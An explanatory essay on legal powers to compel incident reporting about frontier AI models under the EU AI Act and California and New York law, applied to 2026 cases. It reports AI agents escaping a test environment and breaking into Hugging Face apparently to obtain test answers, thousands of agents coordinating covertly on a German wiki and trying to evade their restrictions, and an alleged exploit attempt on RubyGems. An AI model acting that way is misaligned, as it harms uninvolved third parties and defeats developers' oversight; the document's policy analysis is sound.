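# Legal powers to compel information about frontier AI models and to restrict them

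## Trust and compulsion as ways to learn about AI incidents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, trained at or near the largest scale yet reached. Only a handful of companies make them. When something dangerous happens with one of these models, the company's own staff are usually the first to know, and sometimes the only ones. A public body can find out either because the company trusts it enough to tell it or because the law compels the company to do so.

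"Incident" has no settled meaning in this field. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define it broadly as an event that caused harm or a "near miss" that could have caused harm but did not. Their examples of harm range from a $25.6 million fraud that criminals committed using AI to an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Lawmakers have chosen narrower terms for the events that must be reported. The EU uses "serious incident", while California and New York use "critical safety incident".

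### Why outsiders want to know

One reason to learn about AI incidents is to warn other developers. Frontier developers train similar models by similar methods, so a failure at one company may well occur at another. If a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, other developers would want to know before running the same experiment.

Another purpose of reporting is to help contain the harm. A company can shut down its own servers, but it cannot send the police or warn a hospital. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, rests on a finding that prompt reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when a model shows dangerous capabilities. It therefore requires a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell a suitable authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours.

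The last reason is to correct the company. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) lists timely corrective measures by authorities among the benefits of incident reporting, along with public trust. The guidance is for a different part of EU law, which covers high-risk uses of AI.

These purposes are hard to combine. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They divide its aims into learning and accountability, and observe that systems built for both are rare. A body learns most when it promises discretion and avoids assigning blame, but to correct a company it needs to know which company was involved and have some means of making it change.

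Outsiders may struggle to learn from AI incidents without the company's help. Volunteers run public collections such as the AI Incident Database, but Wei and Heim find that these often lack the detail needed to learn from an event, and that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society rather than industry. A model can also misbehave inside the company before any customer has used it, and then there may be nothing for journalists or volunteers to find. On California's reporting form, the developer must state whether the incident arose from internal use.

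### The trust-based model

Computer security has a long-standing example of reporting based on trust. In November 1988 a self-copying program released by a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines, while the administrators trying to stop it had no common point of contact. Within weeks the US defence research agency DARPA funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Anyone who finds a security flaw can report it there. The staff keep the report confidential while they work with the makers of the affected software towards a fix, and then publish a warning. CERT/CC cannot order a company to answer a question, hand over a document or repair a product. It can put pressure on a company only through publication, and by default it discloses a flaw 45 days after first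 contacting the maker, with or without a fix. Otherwise it depends on goodwill. Researchers and companies report problems to it because it has handled earlier ones discreetly, and they would stop if they came to think that it passed their reports to prosecutors.

### The laws that compel

Until recently, learning about frontier AI incidents depended mostly on developers' goodwill. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Two US states have since adopted their own.

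The EU's law is the AI Act of 2024, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page presents as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Much of the act concerns particular uses of AI. It bans some, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for others, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever their use. Its heaviest duties apply to providers (the companies that make the models) of "general-purpose models with systemic risk", the act's category for the most capable models. The act presumes that a model belongs to this category once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

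The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. In the Commission's consolidated text of the act (July 2026), the office's powers are in *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), providers' obligations apply from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office could engage with providers only informally during that year.

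A voluntary Code of Practice, dated July 2025, accompanies the act. Providers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their legal duties. Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company to stay out. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other providers to expect more requests for information.

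California's SB 53 created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers. The act covers developers (the states' word for providers) of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and places more duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries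 of any catastrophic risk it finds in its internal use of its models. Incident reports go to the same office. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's text closely and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. But it gives developers less time to report, and it sets up a new office inside the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Companies do not have to report to New York under the act until it takes effect on 1 January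 2027.

Both legislatures explained why they did not rely on voluntary disclosure alone. Neither accused the industry of hiding incidents, but both found that, although the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, not every developer was disclosing enough or doing so consistently.

The federal government has no counterpart to these laws. Members of Congress have proposed voluntary reporting systems, and Cooley reports that by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law.

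### Five kinds of binding power

A legislature that wants more than goodwill can create five different powers, and the laws just described supply an example of each.

- A duty to report makes the company come forward unasked: a California developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services.
- A power to demand information lets the regulator choose the question: under Article 91 the Commission can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation of a model.
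- A power to inspect or test lets the regulator look for itself: under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can require access to its source code for the purpose.
- A power to order changes or restriction reaches the model as well as the paperwork: under Article 93 the Commission can have a provider withdraw or recall a model.
- A penalty makes refusal expensive: New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident, and up to $3 million for later violations.

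Each of these measures is weak alone. A duty to report works only if the company notices the incident and classes it as one that the law covers. A regulator that can demand information has to know what to ask for, and often it will know only because somebody reported something. Testing does not rely on the company's own account, but few people can examine a frontier model. An order to withdraw a model is a blunt measure without good information about what the model did.

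The table shows who holds which powers. For the EU and the two states, it includes only the powers that their AI laws grant. The federal government has no such law, so its column shows what general law provides.

| Power | European Union | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | None written for AI incidents |
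| Demand information | Yes | No | Only by making rules that add reporting duties | General powers only, such as those of the Federal Trade Commission |
| Inspect or test | Yes | No | No | None written for AI models |
| Order changes or restriction | Yes | No | Not on safety grounds; a large developer may not operate without a filed disclosure statement | None written for AI models; export-control law can serve |
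| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Only for breaches of general law, such as export controls |

The EU column is full, although the act says only that the Commission "may request" documents, access and even the recall of a model. Article 101 makes these requests binding by letting the Commission fine a provider that does not comply. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent of turnover for providers that withhold information or access, but Article 101 sets the same 3 per cent ceiling for every kind of breach it lists. The AI Office may also open what the act calls a structured dialogue with a provider before making any formal request.

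The disclosure statement in the New York column identifies a large developer's owners, addresses and contact persons. The New York State Senate's text forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. A company can lift this restriction by filing the statement and paying its share of the office's costs, however dangerous its model may be. The company must have a contact person to receive the office's inquiries, but the text does not require the company to answer them. The office could fill some of this gap by rule, since it is allowed to add reporting requirements, including for information after an incident.

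The two states' attorneys general can issue subpoenas and seek injunctions under older statutes that are not about AI, so the states have more power than a row of "No" might suggest. Similarly, the federal government has no power designed for frontier models, but an export-control order took two of them offline in June 2026.

The maximum penalties differ greatly. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent of turnover would be more than €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent. California's maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, because the category starts at $500 million. Both states require developers below that threshold to report critical safety incidents, but neither statute sets a penalty for failing to do so. The EU has larger powers, but Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small and the pool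 of qualified outside evaluators as smaller still. He cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that the office should have at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

### Whether compulsion drives out trust

Even where the law requires companies to report incidents, the requirement leaves out most of what a public body might want to know. The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that someone has already been harmed or that a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. Near misses will often fall outside the definition, as will failures in models below the computing threshold. The statute encourages developers to report the latter but does not require it. The state will receive reports of either kind only if companies choose to send them.

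Voluntary reporters might choose differently once the body receiving their reports, or another office such as the attorney general's, can also fine them. Wei and Heim say the prospect of fines could deter such reporters. If many stop reporting, the public body could gain a few compelled reports of grave events but lose many more voluntary reports of smaller events, from which it might have learned to prevent the grave ones. If they keep reporting, the compelled reports add to the voluntary ones.

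## The EU duty to report serious incidents

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, a provider whose general-purpose model carries systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The duty already applied in the spring and summer of 2026, when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and used a German website as a message board. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision.) OpenAI told the Commission about the break-in but did not file a report on every incident. It is hard to say whether the law required it to, because the act does not make clear how serious an incident must be or whether the duty covers unreleased models.

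### What counts as serious

Under the article, a provider must not only report serious incidents but also keep track of them, document them, and tell the AI Office about possible corrective measures, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal that quotes the article. National authorities also receive the information "as appropriate". The firm says record-keeping is emphasized because evidence is easily lost. By the time a provider notices an incident, the data that would explain it may be scattered across the company or overwritten by newer data.

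Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its consequences. As DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, sets out the definition, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads "directly or indirectly" to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
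- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" means that the model need not cause the harm itself, but one of these harms must occur. A model that tries to escape its developer's control and fails, or that escapes without doing damage, has caused none of them. The definition therefore excludes the near misses that Wei and Heim count as incidents, even when a regulator could learn a lot from them.

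The act also does not define how much harm counts as serious. DLA Piper reports broad criticism from industry that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting covers the parallel duty for high-risk AI systems in Article 73, so providers of frontier models can use it only by analogy.

### Deadlines and the reporting template

"Without undue delay" does not specify a number of days. For providers that have signed the Code of Practice, the code's safety and security chapter sets specific deadlines, which the law firm alliance act legal lists.

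| Event | First report due within | In the Article 3(49) definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of the company | 5 days | Not by name |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | Yes |

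A reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause of a death or of disrupted infrastructure is enough to trigger the duty to report. The deadline is shortest for disrupted infrastructure, even shorter than for deaths, presumably because authorities can limit a spreading failure if they hear of it early.

Unlike the code's other deadlines, the five-day deadline covers a type of event that Article 3(49) does not list, cybersecurity breaches. An intrusion therefore meets the statutory definition only if it also causes one of the listed harms. Companies that have signed the code have accepted a deadline for reporting cyberattacks whether or not they cause such harm, but a company that has not signed could argue that an intrusion that damaged nothing is not a serious incident.

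The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). Its stated aim was to make reports consistent and transparent and to help providers keep to the code (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025).

The first report must cover, as far as the provider knows:

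- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the evidence of the model's role;
- what the provider has done or will do in response;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

If the provider does not yet know something, it records that fact. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. They also add any related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses. The reporting duty covers near misses only here, as background to a serious incident.

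The provider must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years. It may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. Act legal finds it surprising that the template has no clear field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

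The Commission also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have less reason to fear that a report will be read as a confession. Act legal compares this to EU data-protection law, under which a company that notifies the authorities of a data breach does not automatically face sanctions, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. The statement is weaker than a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report from some penalties. The Commission has not ruled out fining a company for the conduct its report describes, and an honest analysis of the root cause could supply much of the evidence.

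Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that Article 78(5) also allows the EU to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. The US government could therefore learn about an incident at an American company from the European Commission.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Agents built on the models got out of what was meant to be a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a report by the German technology site Hardwareluxx, dates the start of the attack to 9 July and says that Hugging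 Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

Nobody died or fell ill, and a site for sharing models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, so the part of the definition most likely to apply is serious harm to property. Arnold and Llerena write that the attack imposed a real cost on a company uninvolved in the test, but they also describe the monetary harm as limited. Hardwareluxx reports that other models and datasets on the platform were unaffected. On the wording of Article 3(49) alone, OpenAI could have made a respectable case for not reporting. That case is weaker under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed and which names cyberattacks.

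The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification, according to *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, from the Spanish news agency EFE. A week later, a Commission official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI had informed the Commission before its incident became public, as had Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during similar tests. If so, OpenAI's notice arrived by 21 July, at most 12 days after the attack began. Whether that met the five-day deadline depends on when the company learned that the agents were its own.

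Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, whose full title ends with "If We're Lucky", argue that the duty covered the intrusion but may not cover future incidents. Several features of the case do look like luck. The agents completed an attack on an outside company, OpenAI had signed the code, and accounts of the incident describe only one of the two models as unreleased. If OpenAI had stopped the agents just after they left the test environment, there would have been no victim and no harm to property. If the agents had run only on the unreleased model, OpenAI could have argued that the act did not apply to them at all.

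### DseWiki

Two other OpenAI cases, which became public in September, show that the definition soon stops applying when the harm is slight. One occurred on DseWiki, a disused German wiki for software developers. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* summarises what four outside researchers found there. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages. They stored results on the wiki, sent each other links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to get round their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it misalignment, the field's word for a model acting in ways its developer did not intend.

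Unwanted edits to an abandoned website are hardly serious harm to property. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applies. Yet thousands of agents had pooled their answers on a site their developer was not monitoring, and other developers and regulators would surely want to know that this can happen.

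The duty is also harder to apply when many agents are involved. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that a single system causes an incident in a single occurrence. The paper argues that serious harm can build up over many interactions, and gives as an example the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off market prices within minutes. On DseWiki, no single edit mattered much. A provider that examined each agent's behaviour separately would have found thousands of trivial malfunctions and nothing to report. Counting the malfunctions together describes the event more accurately, but even together they caused none of the harms listed in Article 3(49).

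Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki case. When asked about the wiki on 7 September, Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. EFE and Reuters (as relayed by The Next Web) took him to mean a report on the wiki. However, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the German website.

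Both versions may go back to the same remarks, and the evidence does not settle which is correct. Regnier warned on 7 September that incident reports were "not just a tick-box", and Euractiv bases its statement about the wiki on its own earlier article about that warning. He does not name the incident that the report covered in the words the agencies quote. He could have meant the Hugging Face report, but it would be odd for him to refuse to say when that report came in, since he had confirmed its arrival in July. The agencies' version fits the occasion better, because he was answering questions about the wiki. However, Euractiv's version is later, and its reporter had been in touch with the Commission about which incidents OpenAI had reported.

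If OpenAI did report the wiki, the date matters. The agents' activity ended on 2 July, and The Next Web, citing Reuters, says OpenAI's leadership knew of it weeks before the company spoke publicly. If the duty applied, a report made only in September would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to report "without undue delay". However, the law probably did not oblige OpenAI to report the wiki.

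### RubyGems

There is less doubt about the RubyGems case, in which a Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. He said the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software. According to Euractiv, independent security researchers wrote in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI answered that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

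If OpenAI's account is correct, there was nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right that the agents attempted an attack, an attempt that did no damage falls outside Article 3(49). The code's five-day category would cover it only if an attempt can amount to a "serious cybersecurity breach", which is a strained reading. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incidents" rather narrowly. It may well do so, but the wording of the act supports a narrow interpretation.

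As with any duty to report, the provider is the first to decide whether the law covers an event. The AI Office knew about RubyGems because outsiders had published their findings.

### Models used only inside the company

A more basic uncertainty is whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. The Next Web reports that OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach mainly to an internal research model that it had never released. If the Act does not cover such models, OpenAI's report to the Commission about this one was voluntary, regardless of the form it used, and the next company may choose not to report.

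A reporting duty that begins at release would miss models while they are used only inside the company, which is when outsiders know least about them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Some models may never be released. Arnold and Llerena expect that the models developers run internally will usually be more capable than those the public can use, and that they may run with fewer safeguards, especially in tests of dangerous abilities.

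The case against coverage starts with Article 2(1)(a), which sets the act's scope. The act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. (A model is the trained component, and a system is the working product built around it, such as a chatbot or an agent.) A company that keeps a model to itself has not, in the ordinary sense, placed it on the market. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. According to a summary by the compliance website SAIG, a model is in principle exempt if it is used only for internal processes and has no consequences for third parties or for people's rights. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly refers to internal use, as Pistillo observes.

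Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Hugging Face intrusion began during a test. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers consider testing outside the act's reach because of this exemption.

Others read the same provisions differently. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the act may cover models which their makers never release, and that companies cannot assume that whatever stays in-house stays out of scope. Pistillo works through the possible routes:

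- Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" so as to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer whose European staff work with an internal agent may fall under it.
- The act also applies to those who use AI systems and have an establishment in the EU, which might catch the European office of an American developer.
- It applies, too, where people in the EU use a system's output, wherever the system itself runs.

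All these routes depend on AI systems, whereas Article 55 binds providers of models. Covering the model itself requires stretching the meaning of "placing on the market", which the Commission has begun to do. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, an account of the Commission's guidelines, lists internal use as an example of placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might qualify, but one that researchers only study probably would not.

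The preamble offers some support for a wider reading. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. However, it can also refer to the development of a model that the company later sells. According to Pistillo, a provider's duties for a model that the act covers extend back to the period before release, but this does not show that the act covers a model that is never released. Awkwardly, this means that if OpenAI later put its research model on the European market, the July incident might become reportable long after the five-day deadline had passed.

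Pistillo proposes treating internal use as the point at which the act begins to apply. Work on a model before the company uses it internally would remain exempt under Article 2(8), and models that the company develops and uses solely for scientific research would remain exempt under Article 2(6). On this reading, each provision has an effect, and the duty begins when a model starts acting on real tasks. Applying it to the Hugging Face case requires more facts. If OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for their ordinary work, the act would apply despite the test. If they were still only evaluating it, the Article 2(8) exemption would hold. If they used it only for research, the outcome would depend on whether research that feeds into a company's next product is still "scientific" under Article 2(6).

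Another argument for applying the act relies on the agents' escape. MLex (2026) explains that the exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents ended up acting on a real company's systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told MLex that the act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. Hardwareluxx attributes a similar view to a Commission official, who holds that the act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. The result is sensible, but the reasoning is shaky because OpenAI did not set out to test its models on Hugging Face, and a failed attempt at a closed test is not obviously a real-world test.

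The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He argued that the danger arises once the technology exists, even if the company has not offered it to the public. He said the act needs an update if the exemption does shield models that escape during testing.

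The narrow reading is stronger on the present text for a model that never leaves the company and is not used to run or build its products. The Commission's view is most persuasive where an internal model helps to run or build something that customers use. The Commission cannot settle the point itself, because the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the act means. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. According to Constantin's account of that report, the AI Office found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information.

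## Incident reporting in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents involving frontier models, including models they have not released, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves its coverage of unreleased models in doubt. The difficulty in California is how much harm an incident must cause before the law requires a report. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a state official told legislators that the event fell below the reporting threshold. New York's RAISE Act defines reportable incidents the same way.

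### What counts as a critical safety incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, contains four kinds of critical safety incident. They stand in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output), or their modification or exfiltration, if death or bodily injury results;
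- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The amended RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate prints it, repeats this list in section 1420 without changing a word.

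Much depends on "catastrophic risk", which both statutes also define identically. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage is only part of the test. The model must also be doing one of three things in the incident:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
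- evading the control of its developer or user.

Risks from lawful federal government activity do not count, nor do risks from information that is already public in much the same form. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

Under these definitions, a developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt. This is strange because a company cannot take back stolen weights and the authorities would want to know at once. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report such a theft.

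California's lawmakers deliberately narrowed the definition of an incident. A bill analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment to SB 53 that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". New York's governor had a similar concern about the first version of the RAISE Act. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments addressed this by following California.

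California law also contains a second, slightly wider definition, in the Labor Code chapter through which SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers. This definition applies the same list to foundation models, which are general-purpose models of any size, and adds tampering with a model's weights that results only in property damage. It does not expand what companies must report. It determines which employees are protected, namely those responsible for handling the risk of such incidents.

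### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

The two reporting duties differ mainly in timing.

| | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every developer of a frontier model | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at accredited New York universities is exempt |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
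| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to believe so reasonably |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Contents | Date; reasons why the event qualifies; short, plain description; whether it was associated with internal use | The same |
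| Public-records requests | Reports are exempt | Reports are exempt, even after the office passes them to another public body |
| Reports by the public | Allowed; the office may review them | Allowed; the office may review them |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
| Who sues | Only the attorney general | The attorney general; the act creates no right for private parties to sue |

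The event that starts the reporting period may matter as much as the period's length. In California, a company could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its own investigation classifies the event as one, which can take weeks. This argument is harder to make in New York, because the 72-hour period can also start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, therefore advises companies to record when the relevant facts became known and who assessed them.

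The 24-hour duty applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, which limits its use as an early warning. If thieves copied a model's weights and threatened to use the model to attack a hospital the next day, the 24-hour deadline would not apply, because the theft does not meet the definition until someone is injured. Most companies would call the police, but neither statute requires them to. The duty would apply if a model had already injured someone and seemed likely to injure more people.

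A developer can meet the content requirements in one paragraph. The EU's template asks for a root cause analysis, but neither state does. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend the report but does not have to. The report must be truthful, because both states allow the same penalties against a large developer for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk as for a missing report. Neither state penalizes a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

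Members of the public and developers can both submit incidents confidentially through California's portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company in Hugging Face's position could presumably use it. But anyone filling in the form is asked to explain why the incident qualifies, and the victim of an intrusion will rarely know whether the model deceived its developer. The office must review developers' reports but need not review those from the public.

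Confidentiality rules keep incident reports from journalists and competitors but allow them to be shared within government. In California, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", and must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when they do. New York's office may send reports to other governmental entities, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the codified text of section 1422. It must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue over them, but it does not have to weigh the risks to trade secrets.

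*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. The wider wording of New York's act seems to allow this. It is less clear whether California's law does, because "appropriate state agencies" may mean only California's own.

New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It protects assessments of internal risk that developers submit under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The error probably came from copying California's law, which puts that duty in its transparency section. A court would likely read the exemption as lawmakers intended, but a developer deciding how frankly to write its assessments might prefer not to rely on that.

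Both offices may also accept a federal reporting scheme in place of their own, as the law firm Davis Polk notes of New York's. The scheme must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that chooses it and then breaks its rules violates state law. The scheme can be set out in a federal guidance document rather than a statute, so Congress would not need to act first. New York's office would still receive the reports, because developers there must send it a copy of whatever they file with federal authorities. California's statute has no such requirement, so its Office of Emergency Services could approve a scheme that stops reports from reaching it.

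### Summaries of internal risk and annual reports

Even if no incident has occurred, large developers must send California a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. They submit these summaries through a separate confidential channel, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Like incident reports, the summaries are exempt from the public-records law.

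New York copied this duty and gave its office more control over the timing. A California developer can replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by telling the state in writing, while a New York developer needs the office's agreement. National Law Review reports that the Department of Financial Services wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter.

The state could learn of a danger from the summaries before anybody is hurt, which will seldom happen with incident reports. The developer largely decides how much the summaries contain, because the duty covers "any assessment" and the developer chooses how to assess internal risk when it writes its safety framework. Neither statute defines "internal use", so a developer might take the term to cover staff who write code with an unreleased model but not researchers who are still testing it.

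Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity by its agents in May, two months before the intrusion. If the company assessed the risk at that time and treated testing as internal use, its next summary should have mentioned the assessment, but the public cannot find out whether the summary did.

The public will get a yearly summary of incidents. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, from the state's report tracker, California Agency Reports, lists the first one as due that day. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may not have many incidents to aggregate, and readers could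 often guess which company an anonymised case concerns. Even a count of zero would be informative, because it would show whether the definition of a critical safety incident ever applies in practice.

California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year, starting by the same date. Its task does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which attracted criticism in 2026. New York's office must publish annual reports starting a year later, from 1 January 2028, and can recommend changes to any part of the act.

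### The Hugging Face intrusion under the two statutes

An intrusion into another company during an internal test, with nobody hurt, is close to the hardest case for these definitions. Two of the four kinds of incident are easy to rule out because they require death or injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody was killed or injured as a result. For the same reason, the clause on model weights would not have applied even if the agents had copied every model on Hugging Face's platform.

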